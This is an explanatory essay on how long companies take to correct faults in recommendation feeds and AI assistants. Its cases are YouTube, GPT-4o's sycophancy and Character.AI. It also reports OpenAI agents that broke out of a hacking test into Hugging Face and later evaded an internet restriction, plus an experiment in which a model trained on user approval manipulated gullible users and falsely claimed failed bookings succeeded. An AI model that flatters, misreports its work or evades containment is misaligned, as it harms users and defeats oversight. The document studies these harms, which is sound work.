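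YouTube came under the most pressure for recommending conspiracy theories and other "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Journalists, academics and legislators had complained about them. Advertisers had also boycotted YouTube from March 2017 over the videos their advertisements appeared beside, and YouTube responded by removing advertising from videos it considered questionable. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, a change affecting under 1% of the content on the site, but it left the videos up.

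To find such videos, YouTube asked outside evaluators to rate a sample, with up to nine opinions on each, and trained models on the ratings to judge the rest. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* claimed in December 2019 that over 30 changes had cut US watch time of such videos by 70%. The figure covers only watch time from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to, and compares four weeks in September and October with January.

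Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid checked the claim from outside the company in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020). Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos that YouTube recommended after it. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos and used a classifier to estimate how likely each was to promote a conspiracy theory, based on its title, transcript and comments. The classifier flagged 86% of the videos that people judged to be conspiratorial, and people agreed with 78% of its flags.

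The share of recommendations that led to conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and fell to 3% in early June 2019. Faddoul and colleagues considered this mostly consistent with YouTube's claims. They then gave more weight to recommendations that appeared beside popular videos, since more people see those. The weighted share had been rising steadily since May 2019, and by early 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced its measures.

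The 70% and 40% figures are compatible because YouTube measured how long people watched, while Faddoul and colleagues counted what YouTube offered to an anonymous visitor with no viewing history. Their study can't show whether regular viewers of conspiracy videos got more or fewer of them. The study also began during a boom in such videos, so part of the later fall might have happened without any action by YouTube.

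The researchers found that YouTube rarely recommended videos about a flat earth, miracle cures or the 9/11 attacks, the three examples in its announcement, but still often recommended videos about other conspiracy theories, including QAnon. They suspected that well-publicised topics got closer scrutiny. If so, YouTube fixed the problem more thoroughly for those topics than for conspiracy theories in general.

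The lag between the start of the problem and the start of its decline could be about six months or about seven years. Recommendations of conspiracy videos boomed in late 2018 and began a consistent decline in April 2019. If YouTube's switch to watch time caused the problem, it began in 2012. That longer estimate is harder to defend, because nobody has shown that the switch was the cause, and YouTube changed much else in those years. The order of YouTube's measures also gives some support to Christiano's expectation that proxies become harder to repair. YouTube could count clicks and minutes directly, needed surveys to estimate satisfaction, and was still trying to define quality after that.

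### GPT-4o: days or ten months

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and the added reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

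Suppose, for example, that training reinforces either a candid answer or a flattering one, based on the sum of a quality score and a user-approval score.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The numbers are invented. The flattering answer gets the higher total score once approval counts for more than about 29% of it, although the quality scores have not changed and the candid answer's is still higher. Several small changes could together push the weight on approval past that point, even if none would do so alone.

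Besides giving irritating praise, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI, which recognised that this could endanger mental health. Before release, some of its expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The standard tests looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new model, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns.

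By Sunday the company could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that this had been a mistake. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole lag was about five days, and no court or regulator had to intervene. The correction also went against the A/B test result, which makes it the best evidence here that a company may override its own approval data.

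The fault was unusually easy to notice, however, because the model's personality changed within two days and users could compare it with what they remembered from the week before. If the same change had arrived in ten small steps over a year, each version would have seemed much like the last. The repair was also easy, because an acceptable older model was ready to use. Reverting to an older model would not fix a fault that all the available versions share.

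OpenAI's April repair left a good deal of sycophancy in GPT-4o, at least by the company's own count. OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the most recent GPT-4o.

Many users had grown fond of GPT-4o and protested at losing it, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Optimists expect user complaints to lead companies to correct harms, but these complaints led OpenAI to partly undo a change that had reduced one. Flattery was not the only reason users wanted the model back, since many preferred its warmth or had built habits around it. Restoring it for people who asked is also different from making it everyone's default, but the people who ask for an agreeable model may include those it harms most.

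OpenAI removed GPT-4o from consumer ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, relatives of several users had sued the company over deaths in which they allege the model played a part. When it announced the removal, OpenAI said that only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That share was bound to be small because free users could not choose the model, but OpenAI still gave up much less usage by removing it then than it would have in August 2025.

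The lag was five days or nearly ten months, depending on what counts as the fault. OpenAI corrected the April update, a distinct fault, within days. But GPT-4o, which had a more general tendency to flatter people, remained available for 294 days after the update. Even that count may start too late, because the model had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, which would make the lag 21 months. The longer figures are a better guide to cumulative harm, because they measure how long a person could keep talking to a flattering model. They overstate how many people were exposed, though, since most users had moved to GPT-5 by the end.

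How far later models appear to have corrected their sycophancy depends on how developers measure it. For GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts designed to elicit sycophancy and examined a sample of real replies. Anthropic relies partly on automated audits, in which one model plays the user in many test conversations and another grades the transcripts. When it announced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic reported low rates of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions in such an audit.

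Results from different developers are not comparable because each developer uses its own prompts and its own standard for what counts as flattery. Both methods grade replies or conversations, so they can't establish whether people make worse decisions after a year of using an assistant. The automated audit is an early version of the arrangement that worries Christiano, although people can still read the transcripts and check the grades.

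### Character.AI and the Hugging Face break-in

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, with a daily time limit until then. The concern was that teenagers were becoming intensely attached to the characters and that some had been seriously harmed. Parents made much of the evidence public. The restriction came 13 months after the first lawsuit over a teenager's death and about three years after the service opened to the public.

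Character.AI withdrew the conversations from minors altogether instead of trying to make them safe, which was a much blunter repair than changing a weight. The ban is easy to verify in principle, since a 15-year-old either has access or does not. Its effect depends on how well the company can tell who is a minor, and it does nothing for adults with the same attachment.

In the second contrasting case, the harm was to a company rather than to users. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be confined to a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it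 began.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). On 20 September, another agent in training got around an internet restriction and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

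A pause prevents harm while it lasts but is not yet a correction, and the September incident suggests that the safeguards added over the summer were incomplete. Even so, OpenAI was willing to interrupt work central to its business, perhaps partly because of who was harmed. Hugging Face had computer logs, security staff and good reason to publicise a break-in, so detection and attribution together took days. A lonely teenager or a flattered investor has none of these advantages and may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

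### Where the time went

Assistants are not clearly updated faster than feeds. YouTube made its 30 or more changes to borderline recommendations in under eleven months, about one every ten days, while OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in roughly a year. Facebook built the first version of MSI in little more than a month. Haste caused some of the original problems, because Facebook had little time to study what MSI's points would encourage and OpenAI relied on a short A/B test.

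The four parts of the lag vary much more across the cases than release speed does. For Facebook's angry reaction, someone suspected the fault before launch and data scientists confirmed it in 2019, but the company didn't decide to stop rewarding anger until September 2020. An instant repair would have shortened the delay for users by only about two weeks. For GPT-4o's April update, the decision took hours once the fault was clear.

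The effect on business explains part of this difference. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time was good for business, and its borderline policy affected under 1% of content. Facebook refused to extend its limit on reshare chains if doing so would materially reduce interaction, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after its removal upset paying customers. The angry reaction fits this explanation less well, because removing its weight did not reduce activity. Managers may have expected that it would, and a thorough test in 2018 could have brought the fix two years sooner.

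The April rollback is the main exception, since OpenAI gave up a model that test users had preferred. The sacrifice was limited, though, because users got back a model they already knew, and keeping the new one risked the company's reputation. Predictions about assistants should therefore distinguish faults that embarrass a company from faults that mainly please its customers. On this record, companies correct embarrassing faults within days or months, while faults that please customers can last for years and are more likely to be corrected only partly or temporarily.

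### Missing cases and the table of lags

A fault that nobody notices leaves no case history, so known cases make correction look faster and more common than it is. Suppose ten faults begin on the same day. A company fixes four of them after 1, 6, 12 and 33 months, and nobody notices the other six. The known cases will show an average lag of 13 months and a 100% correction rate, although six of the ten faults are still doing harm. Cumulative harms are the most likely to be missing from the record.

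Which cases outsiders can study also depends on leaks and voluntary disclosures. Without Haugen's documents, the weight of the angry reaction would probably have remained secret, both while it was 5 and after it was zero. Companies may also have made successful repairs that they never described, which would make the record look worse than it is. But a company has more reason to publicise a repair than an uncorrected fault.

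The lags below start on the earliest date the product clearly had the fault, with alternatives where that date is disputed. The Character.AI lag starts when the service opened to the public, which may have been before any minor was harmed.

| Fault | Start | Change | Lag | Did the change hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: extra weight for angry reactions | January 2018 | Weight cut to zero, about October 2020 | 33 months | Yes, at least until October 2021 |
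| Facebook: predicted comments and shares on political posts | January 2018 | Less weight in expanded tests, August 2021 | 43 months | No, Meta reversed it in January 2025 |
| YouTube: conspiracy recommendations | Late 2018, or 2012 if watch time was the cause | Fewer recommendations from April 2019 | About 6 months, or 7 years | Partly, with a rebound by early 2020 |
| GPT-4o: the April 2025 update | 24 April 2025 | Previous version restored by 29 April 2025 | 5 days | Yes, but the older version was still sycophantic |
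| GPT-4o: sycophancy in the model generally | April 2025, or as early as May 2024 | Removed from consumer ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | Nearly 10 months, or up to 21 | An earlier removal, in August 2025, lasted only days |
| Character.AI: open-ended chat for minors | 2022 | Access withdrawn, November 2025 | About 3 years | Depends on how well it checks ages |
| OpenAI: agents breaking out of tests | July 2026 | Training pause, announced 18 August 2026 | 38 days to the announcement | No, another agent evaded its limits in September |

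## Experiments on whether user feedback reveals the harm

Companies learn about their products mostly from their users, so a fault that users enjoy can go unnoticed for a long time. Users provide information through their revealed preferences, which are what they choose to do, such as clicking, watching or coming back the next day. They also have stated preferences, which are what they say they want. A man who opens every story about a celebrity divorce may sincerely say in a survey that he wants less celebrity gossip. A company that had tuned his feed to his clicks could discover its mistake by asking him, provided his answers are a better guide to his interests than his clicks.

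### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, makes this comparison on Twitter. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension, which copied the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked timeline and covered the screen so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shuffled together, including whether they wanted to see tweets like that on Twitter.

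Only the order of the tweets was random, so this was not an A/B test. Each person judged both timelines, so differences between people can't explain the results. However, the study can't show how using either timeline for months would affect someone.

The tweets that the ranking picked expressed more hostility between political camps, by 0.24 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of that size moves a typical tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The picked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets alone. The ranking's picks also left readers feeling somewhat worse about the other side (0.17 SD).

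Milli and colleagues asked people which tweets they wanted to see. People rated the political tweets picked by the ranking 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological timeline, but across tweets of all kinds they rated the ranking's picks 0.06 SD higher. The gap between what people clicked on and what they wanted was therefore visible only when political tweets were examined separately. A company that asked about the feed as a whole would have concluded that its ranking was a modest success.

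Other researchers have found similar patterns. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that the ranking favoured emotional and toxic tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024, after Twitter had become X. They compared the values users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. They measured the match as a correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite priorities) to 1 (identical priorities). The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the users followed, but −0.15 for posts that X's ranking promoted. This mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and when the researchers repeated the study, the correlation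 for Republicans was very slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies partly explain the gap. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, while the posts they replied to matched barely or not at all, presumably because people often reply to argue. If so, X could narrow the gap by reducing the heavy weight it gives replies, without asking users anything. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, and fewer than one in ten were replies.

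Stated preferences also had a weakness. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see tweets like them, and kept the top ten. The new timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People seem to prefer tweets that make the feed more pleasant for themselves.

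The ranking had picked about half of a small pool, so readers might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more to choose from. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. But the idea that hostility is bad came from the researchers, not the users' answers.

### Why ranking for quality can pay, and where that reason stops

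Feed companies have a financial reason to look beyond clicks, because they want to keep their users over the long term. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected what platforms have learned about doing so. They held a one-day workshop for 18 people from large platforms and universities, then looked for public evidence on each point, finding much of it in leaked Facebook documents. Several of the researchers worked for platforms, and they favour wider use of such signals, so their optimism deserves some caution.

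When a 2020 experiment gave some Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed, they spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Large platforms are therefore unlikely to give up engagement ranking altogether, and the practical choice is what to add to it.

Facebook tested its quality controls by removing many of them for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. The controls on clickbait and on pages that exist to carry ads made the most difference. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group without the change.

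According to Cunningham and colleagues, the tests that decide whether a company launches a change typically run for one or two weeks. Tests that short would probably have shown losses from both companies' quality controls. Suppose a similar change cuts usage by 0.5% for two months and then raises it by 0.5%. Over the first year the company gains 4% of one month's usage, but over the first quarter it loses 0.5%, so a manager who has to report after three months would cancel the change.

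The delay probably occurs because people need time to learn what a feed is worth to them. A company therefore has a commercial reason to correct faults that eventually drive users away, even if its click figures look good in the meantime.

A user's retention doesn't measure harm to anyone else. A false rumour about a vaccine clinic can keep its readers interested while harming children who have never used the app. Harm to the user affects retention only if the user notices it, connects it with the product and is able to leave. The chronological-feed experiments also missed some effects on other people, because they measured the people whose feeds changed and not their friends or the people who write posts.

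Facebook's 2018 formula for meaningful social interactions illustrates how little a company can learn by asking broad questions. In a comparison with users who stayed on the old ranking, the formula raised the number of people giving the top satisfaction score by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people, with a six-month comparison group, found no difference in general well-being. Yet the formula gave extra weight to angry reactions for 33 months. In other company surveys in 2018, many users said their feeds were getting worse, but the two comparisons gave managers little reason to blame the formula. Changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being or political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

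Questions about single posts are more informative, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used the answers in ranking. Those platforms may be unusual, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes this use of surveys as far from pervasive. Few people answer surveys, so companies train models to predict what everyone else would have said. At one platform, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Even predictions this weak can help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook started ranking political posts partly by predicted answers about whether a post was worth the user's time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

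Asking people to correct their own feeds through settings works less well. On most platforms, no more than a few percent of users change how their feed is ranked. Defaults have a large effect. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to opt in, but 35% left it hidden when that was the default.

### How people rate flattering answers

When people rate an assistant, they are also stating a preference, but they are judging an answer about their own opinions and behaviour. According to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had found by 2024 that such ratings can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful.

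The most prominent study since then is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster in 51% of them. For statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the endorsement rate was 47%.

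The best-known figure from the study, which Stanford Report (2026) repeated, is that models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. This could mean a ratio or a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so "48% more", which would make the models' rate about 58% as a ratio or 87% in percentage points. Percentage points seem more likely, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, so no ratio could be calculated for them. The rate also leaves out replies that took no clear side, so for a typical model it covers only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

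Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom most readers had judged to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with an assistant that either took their side or disapproved.

People whose real behaviour the assistant endorsed felt 25% more in the right than those it criticised, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In the imagined disputes, those it endorsed felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those the assistant had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had endorsed.

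Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and were 13% more inclined to use the same assistant again. Neither a warmer or more machine-like tone nor being told that a human had written the reply changed how flattery affected their judgement of the dispute. Many described the flattering assistant as "fair" or "honest". Fortune (2026) reports that participants rated flattering and critical replies as about equally objective. Users can't easily complain about a bias they mistake for fairness, whereas someone who clicks on a misleading thumbnail soon finds out that it was misleading.

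The experiments have two weaknesses. They had no neutral assistant, so people may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. In the real conflicts, nobody could establish who had been right, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes avoid the second problem because there was a clear majority view.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants either discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, in up to 12 sessions, or had no assistant. The researchers made the neutral assistant by removing validating language from its replies. They chose topics on which flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

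The flattering assistant got higher ratings than the neutral one for helpfulness and for making people feel understood. Its lead did not fade over time, and the feeling of being understood grew. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say it understood them best.

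In a follow-up by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,099 people each discussed a conflict once with an AI assistant. Flattery did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral assistant did. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. However, the two studies measured different things, and Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral assistant because people often took neutral replies as approval.

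Naveed and Fain provide the clearest evidence that people like flattery only up to a point. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, each with different instructions, and tested them on questions with known answers while a simulated user argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and then rated it on five-point scales.

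| Instructions to the assistant | Correct answers after pushback | Respect, compared with the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | – | – |
| None (the model's default) | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Be supportive and mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Agree even against the facts | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

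People liked the accuracy-first assistant least, even though its instructions also told it to be respectful. But they did not like the two flattering versions significantly more than the default. A developer that selects for satisfaction would have reason to avoid the accuracy-first version, but little reason to make the default more flattering. The accuracy test was separate from the conversations, so no participant knowingly chose wrong answers. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the assistant expressed it.

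### Whether better questions would reveal the harm

These results partly support the claim that asking users reveals harm from feeds but not from assistants. A general rating straight after a conversation tends to favour flattery. But Twitter users' stated preferences also favoured their own side, so asking was not a neutral test of feeds either. More specific questions about assistants give different results from a general rating. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 391 people rated the flattering assistant well above the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. A company that asked only about practical advice would not reward flattery, but it would not learn of any harm either.

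A question about life outside the product did reveal a possible harm. After three weeks, users of the flattering assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. No individual user could have reported this as a fault in the assistant, because it was visible only in a comparison between groups. The measure was exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

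A large developer could easily run such a comparison. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group, where d is the size of the effect in SD. Detecting the 0.20 SD fall in social satisfaction would therefore take about 400 people per group. Even an effect of 0.05 SD, usually the most that changes to feeds produce, would take only about 6,400 per group. The harder problem is what a company does if people give higher ratings to the version that makes them less satisfied with their friends.

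Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release. Their experiments show that users' preferences favor sycophancy at first. They can't show that this lasts, because they measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did. Ibrahim and colleagues followed users for longer, but only for three weeks. YouTube's figures were still misleading after three weeks, and Facebook's were wrong after a month. Flattery could still lose users in the long run, as clickbait does.

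That effect is probably weaker for flattery. A woman who leaves her job because an assistant encouraged her to may not know for a year whether it was a mistake, and may then blame the economy. Her husband, who also lives with the result, would not get to rate the advice at all. Participants in the three-week trial rated each conversation at the time. A fairer test would ask people months later how the advice had turned out.

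User complaints are the best evidence against the pessimistic view. People in OpenAI's A/B test liked the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, but feedback after its full release helped the company recognise its mistake within days. Complaints seem to work when flattery is sudden and crude, but they are less likely to reduce the flattery in an ordinary default assistant, which Naveed and Fain's participants rated as highly as any other version.

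Not all users want flattery. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, 45.4% preferred the neutral or the challenging assistant, and those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A developer could offer these users an optional setting, but the majority would still get the flattering version. Average ratings would also not show whether a model had learned to treat vulnerable users differently.

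Businesses that pay for accuracy should push harder for correction, since an assistant that agrees with a mistake in a contract can cost them money, but they still have to notice which assistant is more accurate. In Naveed and Fain's second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with an assistant's feedback. People using the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those using the mildly flattering one, but an automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The task was easy, and a buyer checking harder work would probably have a better chance of seeing which assistant was right.

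## Experiments on personalization in feeds and assistants

In most of the flattery experiments, everyone in a group got the same kind of assistant. Commercial feeds and assistants adapt to each user, so a fault can badly harm one person and not affect another. Companies judge most changes by averages over all users, which can hide such harm.

### Choosing posts and writing answers

A feed can personalize only by choosing among existing posts, whereas an assistant can word a new answer for one person. Suppose a woman has fallen out with her sister. If she watches videos about selfish relatives to the end, a feed will probably show her more of them, but her viewing doesn't show whether she is angry, curious or a family therapist. She might tell an assistant that her sister missed her birthday, that they quarrelled over a loan, and that she feels guilty about it. If she then objects that her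 sister has been ill, the assistant can respond directly, which may help or harm her.

In both feeds and assistants, what the system shows a user affects the data it collects about her next, and this loop can magnify chance differences. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman cites, people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs with an early lead kept gaining, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical set-ups and had little to do with its quality. The ranking was not personalized, but if personalized loops work the same way, two similar users could end up with very different feeds, and it would be hard to tell how the product had affected either of them.

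Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) suggest in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that the feedback loop may be tighter for assistants, meaning a closer connection between observing a user, adapting to her and influencing her again. They name four features that could produce this "feedback-loop tightening".

| Feature | What an assistant can do | Nearest equivalent in a feed |
|---|---|---|
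| Generation | Write or reword an argument to suit the user's last message | Pick among existing posts |
| Semantic inference | Use a fear or objection that the user has put into words | Guess interests from clicks and viewing time |
| Persistent memory | Carry details from one session to the next | Keep a record of past behaviour |
| Universality | Use what it learned about her job when advising on her marriage | Use past viewing to predict what else she will watch |

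Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about what the designs make possible, and they have not measured whether assistants influence people more than feeds do. Memory is the least distinctive of the four, because feeds have kept long records of behaviour for years. Semantic inference can also help users, because they can tell an assistant to stop taking their side, whereas most feeds give them only a few buttons for adjusting what they see.

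Li and colleagues also distinguish three ways an assistant can adapt, which differ in how easily a company could repair them. An assistant may adapt only within the current conversation, and then the effect on the assistant ends with the conversation. It may retrieve stored information about the user, which the company can delete or withhold. Or training on users' reactions may have changed the model, and then the company has to retrain it or return to an older version.

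### Taking a personalized feed away

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the personalized feeds of a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The change cut the time people spent on both platforms. It also showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though it reduced uncivil content on Facebook. It did not detectably change their political attitudes or polarization.

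The chronological feed removed both personalization and the penalties that Facebook's ranking applied to low-quality posts. The loss of those penalties may be why people saw more untrustworthy content. The experiment compared two whole feeds, so it can't show what personalization did by itself.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised a different objection in a 2024 letter to *Science*. Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the ranked feed in the experiment may have contained less of it than usual. This seriously limits how well the finding about untrustworthy content applies to Facebook in ordinary times. It is less clear that the changes explain the lack of any effect on attitudes, because removing the ranked feed in a later experiment on another platform had much the same result.

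*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment run without the company's help, which was possible because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The researchers recruited active American users in the summer of 2023, paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and surveyed the 4,965 who finished. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

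| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on | Effect of switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

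The effects are in percentage points. All the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The comparison for switching it off had about three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users followed while the ranking was on. The ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news outlets, and users began to follow conservative activists. They kept following them after it was turned off, so their chronological feeds still contained those accounts. If this explanation is right, the 2020 experiment may have found no effect on attitudes because the ranking had already affected users before the researchers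 removed it.

The people who gained the ranked feed had earlier chosen not to use it, so they may react differently from the majority who keep the default, which could explain some of the asymmetry. A shift towards conservative opinions is not a harm in itself, and readers will disagree about whether this one was welcome. But the shift was not trivial, since an index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 SD, more than twice as far as ranking changes usually move broad measures.

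This means a platform can fix a fault in its code while the fault's effects persist in users' accounts. A platform that stopped promoting a bad source would still deliver that source to everyone who had followed it while it was being promoted. An assistant's memory could have the same effect. If a flattering model has recorded that a user is a gifted investor whose family doesn't understand him, a less flattering model that reads the same profile starts from that description.

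### A model that learned whom to manipulate

The most worrying experiment on assistants is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from users played by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings.

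The experiment covered four settings. Users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drugs, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. The original model nearly always behaved well, apart from some of its advice on harmful actions. Within a few rounds of training, it had become harmful in all four settings. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. The booking assistant's software always returned an error, but the assistant claimed the booking had gone through, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

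At first, all the simulated users approved of harmful answers. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing users into two groups. Most were independent and disapproved when the therapist endorsed something bad for them. A minority, whom the paper calls "gameable", were gullible or overdependent on the therapist and approved. Each conversation opened with background on the user from which the model could infer the user's group.

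Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while treating the others properly. It did so because tailoring answers to each user gets more approval. If each of 100 users approves only of the answer that suits them, and two want harmful encouragement, a model that gives everyone the same answer gets at most 98 approvals, while one that tailors its answers can get all 100.

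| Policy | Approvals from 98 independent users | Approvals from 2 gameable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone sound advice | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Encourage everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tell users apart and suit each one | 98 | 2 | 100 |

A model that can't tell users apart does best by giving everyone sound advice, so the majority protects the minority. Once it can tell them apart, that protection disappears, and training for approval favours the third policy, which treats the two groups differently. In the experiments, the background did not have to describe anyone as gullible, because any difference between the groups was enough if the model could use it to distinguish them.

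Williams and colleagues infer that training on user ratings is riskier than training on paid raters' ratings. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. Users reveal a good deal about themselves before they rate an answer, so a model could also exploit their individual weaknesses.

Standard tests missed the harm. When the researchers ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. One reason is that such benchmarks consist of general questions, without the cues that trigger the model's bad behaviour. Another is that averaging hides harm concentrated in a small group. If all the harm fell on 2% of users, even a test that used realistic therapy conversations would show at most a two-percentage-point rise in harmful replies.

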